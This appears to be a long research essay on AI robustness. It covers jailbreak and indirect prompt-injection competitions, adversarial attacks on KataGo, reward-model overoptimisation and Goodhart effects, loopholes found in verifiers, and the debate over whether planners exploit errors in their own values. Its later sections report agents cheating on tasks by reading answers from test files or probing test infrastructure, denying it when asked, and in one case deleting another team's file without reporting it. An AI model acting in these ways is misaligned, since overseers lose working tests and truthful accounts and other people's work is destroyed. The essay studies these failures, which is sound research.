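*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the largest public competition to date for which organisers compared robustness with capability, held that same year. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents (models that act through tools such as email or a browser) to violate their policies. The agents ran on 22 leading models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%.

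That low figure of a few per cent is an average over all attempts, including first guesses and dead ends. The organisers also ran a selected set of the attacks against each model, and most models failed on nearly all the targeted behaviours within ten queries. These attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition.

Indirect attacks succeeded far more often than direct ones. For prohibited actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 36.8% for indirect attacks and 4.2% for direct ones. An agent has to read other people's documents to do its job, so it can't distrust them all.

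AISI used attacks from this competition to check whether more capable models are more robust. It plotted robustness against scores on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and found an R² of 0.097, meaning that capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the same data, Davies (2025) of AISI pointed out that the trend was slightly positive. Davies also recalled an earlier hope in the field, which the data do little to support, that smarter models would understand the situation well enough to be impossible to trick.

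They don't rule it out either. An R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. With the competition's 22 models, that is compatible with anything from a slight negative relation (−0.13) to a fairly strong positive one (0.65). Differences in safety training between companies also confound the comparison.

Comparing models within one company's family removes some of that variation. OpenAI tested the three GPT-5.6 models against indirect attacks from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it trained by self-play. The attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Sol is the most capable of the three and Luna the least, at least on the health benchmarks in the Astra card. The differences are small, and OpenAI has not published the models' sizes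 or shown that their safety training was identical. Still, these results show no sign that the most capable model in a family is the hardest to attack.

A 2026 competition on indirect injection had a better design for comparing models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) explains that the organisers gave every model a false name, chosen at random for each participant, so people could not concentrate on a model because of its reputation. They also removed duplicate attacks. To succeed, an attacker had to hijack an agent without the user noticing. Dziemian (2026) reported for Gray Swan that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and that every model failed at least some of the time.

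### The model, its training and its filters

A product may become harder to attack because the underlying model understands more, the developer trained it to resist attacks, or separate filters screen its inputs and outputs. The first two could also affect the model's values, but filters can't because they don't change the model.

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mythos has the looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives it only to organisations it has approved. When Fable blocks a request that Mythos would answer, the cause is the safeguards, not a difference in learned values. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that testers found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in the previous version, Fable 5.1. That result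 applies to the model and its safeguards together, so it can't be credited to the model alone.

Filters can also improve quickly. After a jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted US export controls, Anthropic brought the model back in July 2026 with a new classifier, a separate model that detects dangerous exchanges. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the classifier blocks that jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. This is not evidence that Fable's own judgment improved.

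The causes are a little easier to separate in OpenAI's recent models. OpenAI mainly strengthened the filters around GPT-5.6, but it put more work into training Astra itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the increase. The jailbreak tests in its system card leave out the production filters, so those results measure the model itself.

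The comparison in those tests favours Astra, because the attackers wrote their prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. To check whether the training had carried over to unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. It also tried attackers that could adapt over several turns and differed considerably from those in training. Astra still did better than its predecessors, so the training had also helped against attacks it did not include.

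How much more is uncertain. GPT-Red's indirect attacks, which resemble those in Astra's training, succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and 0.21% against Astra, an 18-fold drop. On Gray Swan's collection, which people outside the company had produced, success within 15 attempts dropped only about threefold. One figure counts single attempts and the other counts fifteen, but converting the Gray Swan rates to single attempts, as if these were independent, still gives a drop of only about 3.5 times. The training probably protects best against attacks like the ones it used, as it did for Howe and colleagues' classifiers. (Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so some of its drop may not be due to training at all.)

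None of this shows how much a more capable underlying model helps. Astra is more capable than Sol, but nobody outside OpenAI can test a version of Astra without the robustness training. Indirect evidence suggests the benefit is modest. Davies reports that one model took AISI about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harmful request. If the model had resisted because it understood harm better, its resistance should have been more even across these requests. Davies attributes the difference to companies' investment in a narrow set of dangers, through both training and separate classifiers.

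Even a gain in robustness that comes entirely from training is only indirect evidence about a model's values. A model that keeps refusing under pressure has learned to apply a rule about requests despite misleading wording. This shows that a judgment the model already makes correctly can survive an attempt to overturn it, but not that the model would give lost friendships the right weight when judging the rotating towns.

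### An opponent that beat KataGo

A Go program's failure leaves less doubt about its cause than a jailbreak does, because the rules of Go settle who has won. A jailbreak could result from weak ability, weak training or conflicting instructions. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it in 2022, learned mainly by playing a vast number of games against itself. These games were used to train a neural network to choose moves and predict the winner from any position. During a game, KataGo uses the network to evaluate positions that might arise several moves later.

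In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) expected average-case performance in Go to predict worst-case performance well, because self-play looks like a natural form of adversarial training. Each copy of the program tries to beat the other, so a weakness should lead to lost games and training should remove it.

They tested this by training a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The second program could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Its training took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won more than 99% of games when KataGo did not look ahead and more than 97% when KataGo looked ahead far enough to be superhuman.

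The opponent loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo would beat easily. It beat KataGo by learning to bring about positions that KataGo misjudges, in which a large group of KataGo's stones forms a ring. KataGo tends to treat the ring as safe until it is too late to save. The same opponent beat other superhuman programs without training against them, and human experts learned to use the strategy and win consistently. People can therefore understand and reproduce this failure, and it doesn't depend on imperceptible details of one network, as the failures caused by many altered photographs do.

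KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with ring-shaped groups to its training. Tests of the program trained this way found that the underlying weakness persisted. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, then examined three defences more systematically, training a new attacker against each one:

- Against a KataGo that had trained on positions built by hand to contain the weakness, the new attacker won 91% of games.
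- After nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve, a further attacker won 81%.
- Against a program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, the attacker won 78%.

Some of these defences worked well against the attacks that researchers already knew, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. The defenders knew this type of position and had thousands of examples of it, but still could not train a program that handled it in general. ResTNet, another Go network that uses transformer layers, reportedly cut an existing attacker's success from about 70% to about 24%. That is a large improvement against a known attacker, but Tseng and colleagues' results suggest the improvement would be smaller against a new one.

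Self-play probably left this gap because both players shared the mistake. If KataGo wrongly rates the player with the ring as winning, then when two copies play each other, the copy that could capture the ring rates itself as losing and avoids such positions. The error rarely makes either copy lose, so training does little to correct it. An opponent with its own network, rewarded only for winning, doesn't start with this error and can learn that the position is good for it.

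The case gives some support to both sides of the argument about self-generated options. KataGo learned almost entirely from positions it had produced itself and became better than any person at judging them, so its competence extended far beyond human examples. But it had a reliable signal to learn from, because every game ended with a winner under fixed rules. An evaluator would have no comparable result for judging whether the rotating towns had been a good idea.

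KataGo also trained only on positions that its own play tended to reach, which left errors for a separate optimiser to find. In self-play, the other copy wrongly judged the ring to be dangerous, so most games never exposed those errors. A planner choosing among social arrangements has no second player to keep it away from its evaluator's errors. If the evaluator overrates an arrangement, the planner can choose it, much as some agents have learned to exploit errors in how they are scored.

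## Experiments in which search selects the options

When a planner proposes arrangements, scores them and picks the one with the highest score, its evaluator faces conditions somewhere between natural shift and attack. Nobody is trying to make the evaluator fail, but an option is more likely to be picked if the evaluator overrates it. How much this matters depends on how many options the planner compares and how badly the evaluator can overrate one.

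### The optimiser's curse

Suppose an evaluator scores three arrangements, all worth exactly 0, with a random Gaussian error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. With 1,000 arrangements, the highest averages 3.24. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should therefore expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006.

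Comparing options is still worthwhile. If the true values also vary, again with a standard deviation of 1, the top score among 1,000 arrangements averages about 4.6, and half of that is real. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the general rule for true values and errors that are independent, Gaussian and centred on zero:

Expected true value = score × variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)

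A planner given both variances could shrink every score by this factor and would no longer overestimate its chosen option on average. Shrinking all the scores equally wouldn't change its choice, and comparing more options would still improve the result.

### One bad error in 10,000

The rule fails if a few errors are much worse than the rest. Suppose an evaluator judges 9,999 of every 10,000 arrangements sensibly, but gives the remaining one a score higher than any sound arrangement can get. The rotating towns might be that one. If the planner draws N arrangements at random, it will choose a badly overrated one whenever the draw contains at least one. With p as the share of badly overrated arrangements, the probability of this is

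1 − (1 − p)^N

| Options compared | One in 10,000 overrated | One in 1,000,000 overrated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 9.5% |
| 10,000,000 | Almost 100% | 99.995% |

With ten options, the planner is almost certainly safe. The chance that it picks a bad one rises to about even at 7,000 options, and at 100,000 it almost certainly picks a bad one, although the evaluator is the same.

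If a larger evaluator made these errors a hundred times rarer, the risk with 100,000 options would fall from near certainty to about 10%, as the last column shows. This large benefit would disappear if the planner also compared a hundred times as many options. More computing power can allow both a better evaluator and a longer search, so it isn't obvious whether the error rate would fall faster than the number of options grows.

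Ordinary testing would probably miss the problem. People who checked the evaluator's scores on 1,000 random arrangements would have less than a 10% chance of seeing one of the bad errors. They would need to check about 30,000 for a 95% chance. With either sample, the evaluator's average accuracy would look excellent.

Nobody has measured p for an evaluator of social arrangements, and real proposals aren't independent random draws. A planner that builds proposals from parts that have worked before may rarely find a badly overrated one, but a search that adjusts one proposal step by step may find one much sooner than the table suggests.

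### Light and heavy tails

Real errors vary in size, so it matters how quickly they become rarer as they get bigger. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Gaussian errors have a light tail. The table gives the average true value of the highest-scoring option in two simple cases. In both, true values are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and errors are independent of them. The light-tailed errors are Gaussian with the same standard deviation. The heavy-tailed errors are always at least 1 and exceed any larger number x with probability 1/x³.

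| Options compared | Light-tailed errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | about 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | about 0.04 |

The two evaluators are equally useful with ten options, but with a million, the one with light-tailed errors finds an excellent arrangement while the one with heavy-tailed errors does hardly better than picking at random. A very high score usually combines a high true value with a lucky error when errors are light-tailed, but usually comes from one enormous error when they are heavy-tailed. Among a million options, the largest heavy-tailed error is typically over 100, while the best true value is below 5, so true value has almost no influence on which option scores highest.

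Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They also examine a common safeguard. Developers who train a language model against a reward model often penalise it for moving far from its original behaviour, measured by the KL divergence between its old and new distributions of answers. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the language model can get an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to its original behaviour and producing no better answers. Suppose that once in every 100,000 answers, it gives one that the reward model overrates by a million points. This adds ten points to its average score and leaves nearly everything else unchanged.

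The same paper tested whether existing reward models have such tails. Kwa and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters to score 16,000 answers from a chat model, and the scores looked roughly Gaussian. They then searched for high-scoring strings of text, using a gradient-guided method like those used for jailbreaks. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers. These results are encouraging, because a light tail in the scores suggests a light tail in the errors. But the search covered very little of a space of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and a stronger method might have found a more extreme score.

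Capping the scores would remove the heavy tail, and Kwa and colleagues note that this prevents the failure they describe. But a cap that preserves the ranking wouldn't help a planner that takes the top-scoring option. In the example with one bad error in 10,000, the planner would still choose the overrated arrangement if it ranked first, however small its lead.

Even light-tailed errors can mislead a planner if they depend on an option's true value. Kwa and colleagues construct a case in which the evaluator scores very good and very bad options perfectly, but adds an error with a standard deviation of 2 to middling options, meaning those within 1 of the average. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. Yet with 1,000 options, the best option scores a little over 3, while the highest-scoring middling one scores more than 6. The planner therefore almost always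 picks a middling option, and comparing more options can't get it beyond a true value of 1.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* describes a case in which large errors go with low true value. Harder optimisation then drives the true value towards zero, and it falls faster when the tail of the errors is lighter, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest. A developer would therefore need to know more than the shape of the tail. For the rotating towns, they would also want to know whether the evaluator tends to overrate arrangements that are bad in a particular way, such as those that scatter friends.

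### Overoptimised reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by three researchers at OpenAI, measured this effect in 2022. The experiment would have required a huge number of human judgments, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used its preferences between pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A language model then generated many answers to each prompt, a proxy selected the answer it scored highest, and the gold model scored that answer.

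The gold score first rose and then fell as the proxy chose among more answers. This formula fitted the results:

Gold score = d × (α − β × d), where d² = ln(n) − (n − 1)/n

Here n is the number of answers compared and d measures the selection pressure. d² is the KL divergence produced by taking the best of n answers, which grows only with the logarithm of n, from about 5.9 for 1,000 answers to about 10 for 60,000. α is the benefit from light selection, and β is the rate at which errors reduce that benefit. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and past that point the answers that score highest on the proxy get worse. The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

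With the amount of training data held fixed, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, which the paper interprets as an improvement in robustness. This is one of the clearest cases of scale alone making an evaluator more robust when search selects the options. More training comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Using a larger language model to write the answers didn't make the overoptimisation worse, but the paper compared only two sizes.

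The optimiser's curse can't explain why the gold score fell, because with independent Gaussian errors the gold score would have kept rising, only more slowly than the proxy's. The paper attributes the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then give high scores to answers so long that the rule no longer holds. Kwa and colleagues similarly suspect that the proxy's errors depended on the true value. Because the gold model is not a person, the experiment leaves out any mistakes that people make when comparing answers.

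In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a larger version of the experiment to test how much more human judgment would help. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then had it choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score it reached at any number of answers.

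This peak grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, so the returns to more data diminish very quickly. If the peak were proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 40%, and raising it another 40% would take about 60 billion comparisons. The fitted curves include an added constant, so the actual percentages differ, and for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fits almost as well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992). But the data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root.

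Aouad and colleagues derive the same pattern from a model in which each answer's value is independent of every other's, so learning about one answer reveals nothing about the rest. An evaluator of social arrangements should be able to do better, because someone who understands why people value lasting friendships can use that understanding to judge the rotating towns without having seen anyone compare them with something else. The slow growth in the experiment suggests either that the proxies gained little from this kind of understanding or that they had already gained most of what the task allowed, but we can't tell which from the experiment.

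Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*) prove that, under certain conditions, an extremely capable agent that maximises a fixed score over outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless the score contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, an agent acting at random is harmless, because reaching the rare outcomes where the score is badly wrong takes skill. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results, much like stopping at the peak of the gold score.

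The proof describes a world where almost all possible outcomes are far worse than the present one, so optimising for a nearly arbitrary goal destroys most of what people value. That description is plausible for an agent that can rearrange everything, but less so for a planner choosing among arrangements that all keep people fed, housed and free to object. The result also applies to a fixed score, whereas people could correct an evaluator as they see what it recommends.

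Stopping at the peak requires knowing where it is. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate it in advance, and that developers should therefore accept a limit on how hard they optimise general-purpose systems. In the OpenAI experiment, researchers did predict results well beyond their first measurements, but only because the gold model could score every winning option. The equivalent for social arrangements would be to try some of those the planner ranked highest and see how people's lives went.

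### The most cat-like image

In an online discussion of whether human values are fragile, a commenter proposed finding the picture that an image classifier rates as most cat-like and checking whether it looks like a cat. Adversarial examples prove that a network's concepts can differ dramatically from people's, but the commenter suggested that only a deliberate attack might find the difference. A system that optimises the world for its imperfect idea of the good isn't making such an attack. If the picture does look like a cat, then by analogy the world that a learned evaluator rates highest might also be good.

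The plain version of the test gives discouraging results. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune produced pictures that meant nothing to people but that leading classifiers assigned to a familiar class with over 99% confidence. Some looked like television static and others like abstract patterns. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert similarly reported that searching for pictures that strongly activate parts of a network usually produces noise and fine repeating patterns if the search can change every pixel freely.

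Researchers got much more meaningful pictures from the same classifier by restricting the search, for example by penalising fine-grained noise or requiring the picture to keep its effect after small shifts and rotations. In 2016 Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues went further and searched only among pictures that a second network, trained to produce natural-looking images, could generate. The pictures that most strongly activated the classifier's output for a class were then usually recognisable and sometimes almost lifelike. The classifier had therefore learned a good deal about what the objects look like, but its scores could be trusted only for a limited range of pictures.

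Adversarially training the classifier also helps. Santurkar and colleagues found in 2019 that a simple search for pictures that such a classifier scores highly produces recognisable objects without a second network. This is some evidence that training an evaluator against deliberate attacks also protects it when its own scores guide the search.

Model metamers provide another test of the same idea. A model metamer is an artificial input that produces nearly the same activity in some layer of a network as a natural input does. Researchers make one by adjusting noise until the layer's activity matches that produced by, for example, a photograph of a cat. If the network ignored the same details as people do, people would see a cat in the metamer too. Feather and colleagues reported in 2023 that metamers from the late layers of leading vision and hearing models were often completely unrecognisable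 to people. Adversarial training made them more recognisable, but not fully so.

Other networks mostly failed to recognise these metamers too, and those they did recognise tended to be the ones people recognised. Much of the mismatch with people was therefore specific to each network, so a second evaluator trained separately might catch many of the first one's worst errors. Aouad and colleagues cite work finding that combining several reward models reduces overoptimisation but doesn't eliminate it, presumably because models trained on similar data share some mistakes.

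The analogy with values has two weaknesses. First, developers train a classifier to tell cats from other things, not to judge which of two cats is more cat-like, so there is no particular reason to expect the picture it scores highest to show a good cat. A reward model at least learns from comparisons. Second, the meaningless pictures look nothing like photographs, whereas a planner would presumably consider only coherent proposals. A planner that draws its ideas from a model of what people might plausibly suggest is closer to the restricted search, which worked. But the restriction kept the pictures close to existing ones, and a superintelligence would be most useful for ideas that nobody has had.

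### Search programs and faulty verifiers

A strong search can exploit gaps in a verifier, a program that checks whether a proposed solution is correct. This can happen even though people write the verifier's rules explicitly, which makes it seem safer than a learned evaluator. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has language models propose programs and keeps the ones that score best. Terence Tao, who used it with colleagues on dozens of mathematical problems, reported in 2025 that it was extremely good at finding loopholes in their verifiers. One problem asked for a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four other corners. The verifier allowed for tiny rounding errors, so AlphaEvolve placed many corners at almost the same point, where the differences in distance were small enough to fall within that allowance.

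The company Sakana AI had a similar experience that year with a system that writes faster programs for graphics chips. It announced speed-ups of ten to a hundred times, but outside users found that some of the programs didn't work as claimed. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs bypass the correctness check.

Both verifiers would probably have handled an ordinary person's attempts correctly. AlphaEvolve found the gap by generating many candidates and keeping the highest-scoring ones, with no aim of deceiving anyone. These cases support the view that selection without an adversary can produce failures as complete as those from an attack. They also show the advantage of an independent check. Tao's group could see at once that the polygon was not what they wanted and correct the verifier, but people would take much longer to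 discover the same about the rotating towns.

### Agents that cheat on their tasks

Reinforcement learning is also a search, because it tries many behaviours and strengthens the ones that score well. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that developers therefore have to design training tasks carefully, or models will settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. This is called reward hacking, and trained agents often keep doing it on new tasks.

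How often they do it varies enormously. The reward-hacking test in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which they cheat. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. These are some of the results for the 20 models tested:

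| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. But a low cheating rate on one set of tasks doesn't guarantee a low rate on others. In July 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five leading models AISI tested had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

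*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), published the same month, checked 1,518 attempts by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. When the models were given no instruction about cheating, 37.1% of the successful attempts involved it, such as looking up a published solution or reading the answer from the test's own files. The models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task honestly only 26.1% of the time. Earlier audits of the same kind of test had found far less cheating, in one case in only 0.3% of the records. Some of the gap may come from how hard the auditors looked. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes whose use the test can detect automatically, so it doesn't rely on human or AI judges.

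Kouremetis also tried telling the models not to cheat, using a strict prompt that listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure. This reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. The models also cheated differently, with fewer web searches and more probing of the test's infrastructure. Discouraging one loophole moved some of the cheating to another, much as new attackers got around KataGo's defences.

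### Capability or training

Training probably explains most of the difference in how often models cheat. Greater capability isn't enough to prevent cheating, since nearly all the leading models cheated in the cybersecurity tests. It doesn't simply lead to more cheating either, since GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models available, did best in Gray Swan's test, and Sol, from the same developer, had almost the same rate. As with jailbreaks, comparisons of released models are only suggestive.

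Changing the training of a single model gives more direct evidence. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes training models on examples of reward hacking in tasks where it did little harm. Successful hacking on tasks where it would do serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%. The effect was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, so capability may amplify whatever training teaches. But the tasks were artificial and similar in structure, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

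Capability has a clearer effect on the kind of cheating. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways. Because a model can exploit only the loopholes it can find, a low rate of cheating in today's tests would be reassuring about a superintelligence only if its training had also discouraged exploits that no current model could think of.

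Whether agents cheat also depends on what they have seen other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When the agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. On a new problem with no shared record, 70% of the agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't.

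These agents shared their discoveries, so their errors were not independent, unlike those in the example with one bad option in 10,000. If many copies of a planner work together and one finds a kind of arrangement that is overrated, the others could propose more like it. Even if the runs were independent, at Astra's rate of 0.8%, 100 runs would have a 55% chance of including at least one cheat. Someone who kept only the highest-scoring run would then keep a cheat if cheating scored best.

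These agents are a poor model for the rotating towns in one respect. An agent that reads the answer from a test's files is exploiting someone else's scoring, and it may correctly represent that the developers wanted an honest solution. A planner choosing a society by its own values would have to be wrong about what is good to choose badly, and it is disputed whether a reflective agent would search in a way that exposes such mistakes.

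## The dispute over whether a planner seeks out errors in its own values

A planner that chooses among its own ideas has no outside attacker, but its values may still need to hold up in the worst case if its search seeks out errors in them, as an attacker would. AI researchers have argued about whether it does since at least 2022, mostly in online forums and with thought experiments.

### The planner as an adversary

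One forum discussion began with someone asking where an attack on a superintelligence would come from. The questioner understood why a public chatbot needs worst-case robustness, since some of its millions of users try to break it, but said a superintelligence following its own plans has no such users. The questioner thought that if it were trying to break its own safety properties, its designers would already have made a worse mistake elsewhere.

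The most direct answer was that the planning part of the system would supply the attack. The argument has four steps:

1. A learned value function contains errors, and some of them are overestimates.
2. The planner searches for plans that the value function scores highly.
3. A plan that the value function badly overrates has a high score.
4. The search therefore tends to end at such plans, even if nothing in the system wants the value function to fail.

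The answer illustrated this with a common design in which one network predicts the consequences of actions, another proposes promising actions, and a third scores the resulting situations. A tree search explores many sequences of actions and picks the one with the best expected score. The rest of the system therefore searches for whatever the scoring network scores highest, including situations it scores too highly by mistake. The answer exempted systems that only imitate people, and it counted the chatbots of the time among them. The exemption covers less now that developers use reinforcement learning to train language models for long tasks.

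Another participant described a role-playing game whose rules accidentally let players make an enormous explosion from bread, garlic and a weak healing potion. The players use it to end the grand final battle that the game's author had planned in a moment. They are playing well by the rules as written and have nothing against the author.

Experiments on reward models make the first step hard to dispute. The second is true of the design described, but critics deny that capable agents in general work this way. The third needs a qualification, because the planner chooses an overrated plan only if the error raises its rating above that of the best sound plan. If the value function rates a terrible plan as mediocre, the planner still won't choose it.

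The fourth step doesn't hold for every planner of this kind. KataGo has nearly the same design as the planner in the example, and searching makes it much stronger. Apart from its misjudgment of rings of stones, its errors are evidently too small or too rare to ruin the search.

The word "adversary" is also stronger than the argument requires, because the planner only tries to raise the score, not to cause a bad outcome. A value function could still guide the planner well as long as higher scores kept bringing better outcomes. But a participant in the discussion pointed out that raising the score can have the same effect as aiming for a bad outcome when the score and the real goal depend on the same limited resource.

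### An agent that wants diamonds

The participants discussed this using the example of an agent whose designers want it to make diamonds. Its value function scores every familiar case correctly, but it also gives full credit for "liemonds", a hypothetical fake diamond that takes far fewer resources to make.

Suppose a diamond takes 100 units of effort to make, a liemond takes 1, and the agent has 10,000 units available. It can make 100 diamonds or 10,000 liemonds. If the value function counts them equally, the liemond plan scores 100 times as high, and an agent that maximises the score makes no diamonds. A more accurate value function might not help. If it scored a liemond at 5% of a diamond, the liemond plan would still win by 500 to 100. The agent would switch to diamonds only if a liemond's score fell below 1% of a diamond's, because a liemond takes 1% of the effort.

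A critic of the argument accepted that such an agent would take a liemond if someone handed it one, but saw no reason for it to look for one. In training, the agent earned rewards for obtaining diamonds, so it learned habits that lead to them, such as studying geology or visiting jewellers. It never came across a liemond, so it learned no habits that lead to one. Making liemonds also takes different steps from making diamonds, so the agent wouldn't make them by accident. Each real diamond it obtained would also strengthen the habits that led to it.

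The critic also denied that a high score is the agent's goal. A value function helps shape an agent's behaviour during training, but the trained agent doesn't necessarily try to maximise the function's output. Another participant gave the example of GPT-3, which was trained very hard to predict text accurately but wouldn't pick the text that is easiest to predict if it could choose its own training data. On this view, an agent might have a powerful general planning routine but give it goals such as "find a way to make diamonds". The routine would look for plans that make the value function output a huge number only if the agent gave it that goal.

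The argument's defender replied that new situations create errors that ordinary search will reach. Training removes the errors the agent can find in the training environment, but a different kind of liemond may become possible only later, and the agent won't have been trained to avoid it. An agent intelligent enough to invent things it has never seen should be able to think of this new liemond. For instance, an agent that has learned to make money and can think of opening a printing shop is not far from thinking of printing banknotes.

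In the defender's best example, the value function slightly overrates blue diamonds. During training, its scores push the agent a little harder towards whatever produces blue diamonds, so the agent learns to favour blueness without ever examining its own value function. If it later finds a bucket of blue paint, it may start painting diamonds with it. This answers the claim that the agent has no reason to move towards the error, because training gave it one.

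How strong such tendencies become is an empirical question, and both sides were guessing without data. The defender imagined an agent that stumbles on an error in its value function about once every 100 training steps and exploits it until people's corrections fix it some 50 steps later. Those corrections may never penalise the habit of trying odd things, so occasional rewards could sustain the habit. The critic expected it to fade as the agent's diamond-making habits grew stronger. Later experiments on reward hacking give the defender some support, since models that learned to exploit harmless scoring errors also exploited ones that could do serious damage.

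The example also combines two different failures. In the first, the agent has a fairly good idea of what a diamond is and could discover that liemonds don't qualify. The critic expected such an agent to investigate, for instance by reading about diamonds, and to correct its idea. In the second, the agent values both kinds of stone, so it could know everything about their chemistry and still make liemonds without seeing any mistake to correct. The defender compared this with someone who cares about saving lives and decides to freeze people's heads so that a computer can later run their minds. This is a bizarre error by the standard of the evolutionary process that produced the concern for others, since the uploaded people have no genes, but the person sees it as a clever way to save lives.

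The rotating towns might contain a liemond too. An evaluator that has learned to value peace between neighbours may give the same credit to a place where nobody stays long enough to start a feud, and separating people is faster and easier than reconciling them. The critic's reply is weaker here than for diamonds, because separating people doesn't require an exotic line of research, and teachers already do it with quarrelling pupils. The planner could also use chemistry to check whether a stone is a diamond, but it has no comparable test for whether the peace of the rotating towns is the kind that people value.

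### Valuing something and maximising its score

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the problem comes from one way of designing agents. Turner imagined a mother who can choose what her son will care about. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well (Turner calls him value-child), or about doing whatever she would judge to be working hard and behaving well (evaluation-child).

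At first the two boys act alike. Then evaluation-child's model of his mother improves, and he notices that she is attracted to the gym teacher. The model now rates plans involving the gym slightly higher, so he starts spending time there. Once he is far more intelligent, he discovers that if he draws certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilts his head at a certain angle, the model returns a score of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. Value-child has no reason to draw the scribbles, because they wouldn't make him work harder.

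Turner calls evaluation-child's motivation grader-optimisation, meaning that the agent's main or only aim is to increase some evaluator's output. The evaluator can be a physical device that the agent can tamper with, or a calculation in the agent's own head, such as what a wise person would think of a plan after years of study. Someone who rates five ideas for an afternoon with their brother and picks the best isn't grader-optimising, because their aim is to have a good afternoon and the ratings are only a means to it.

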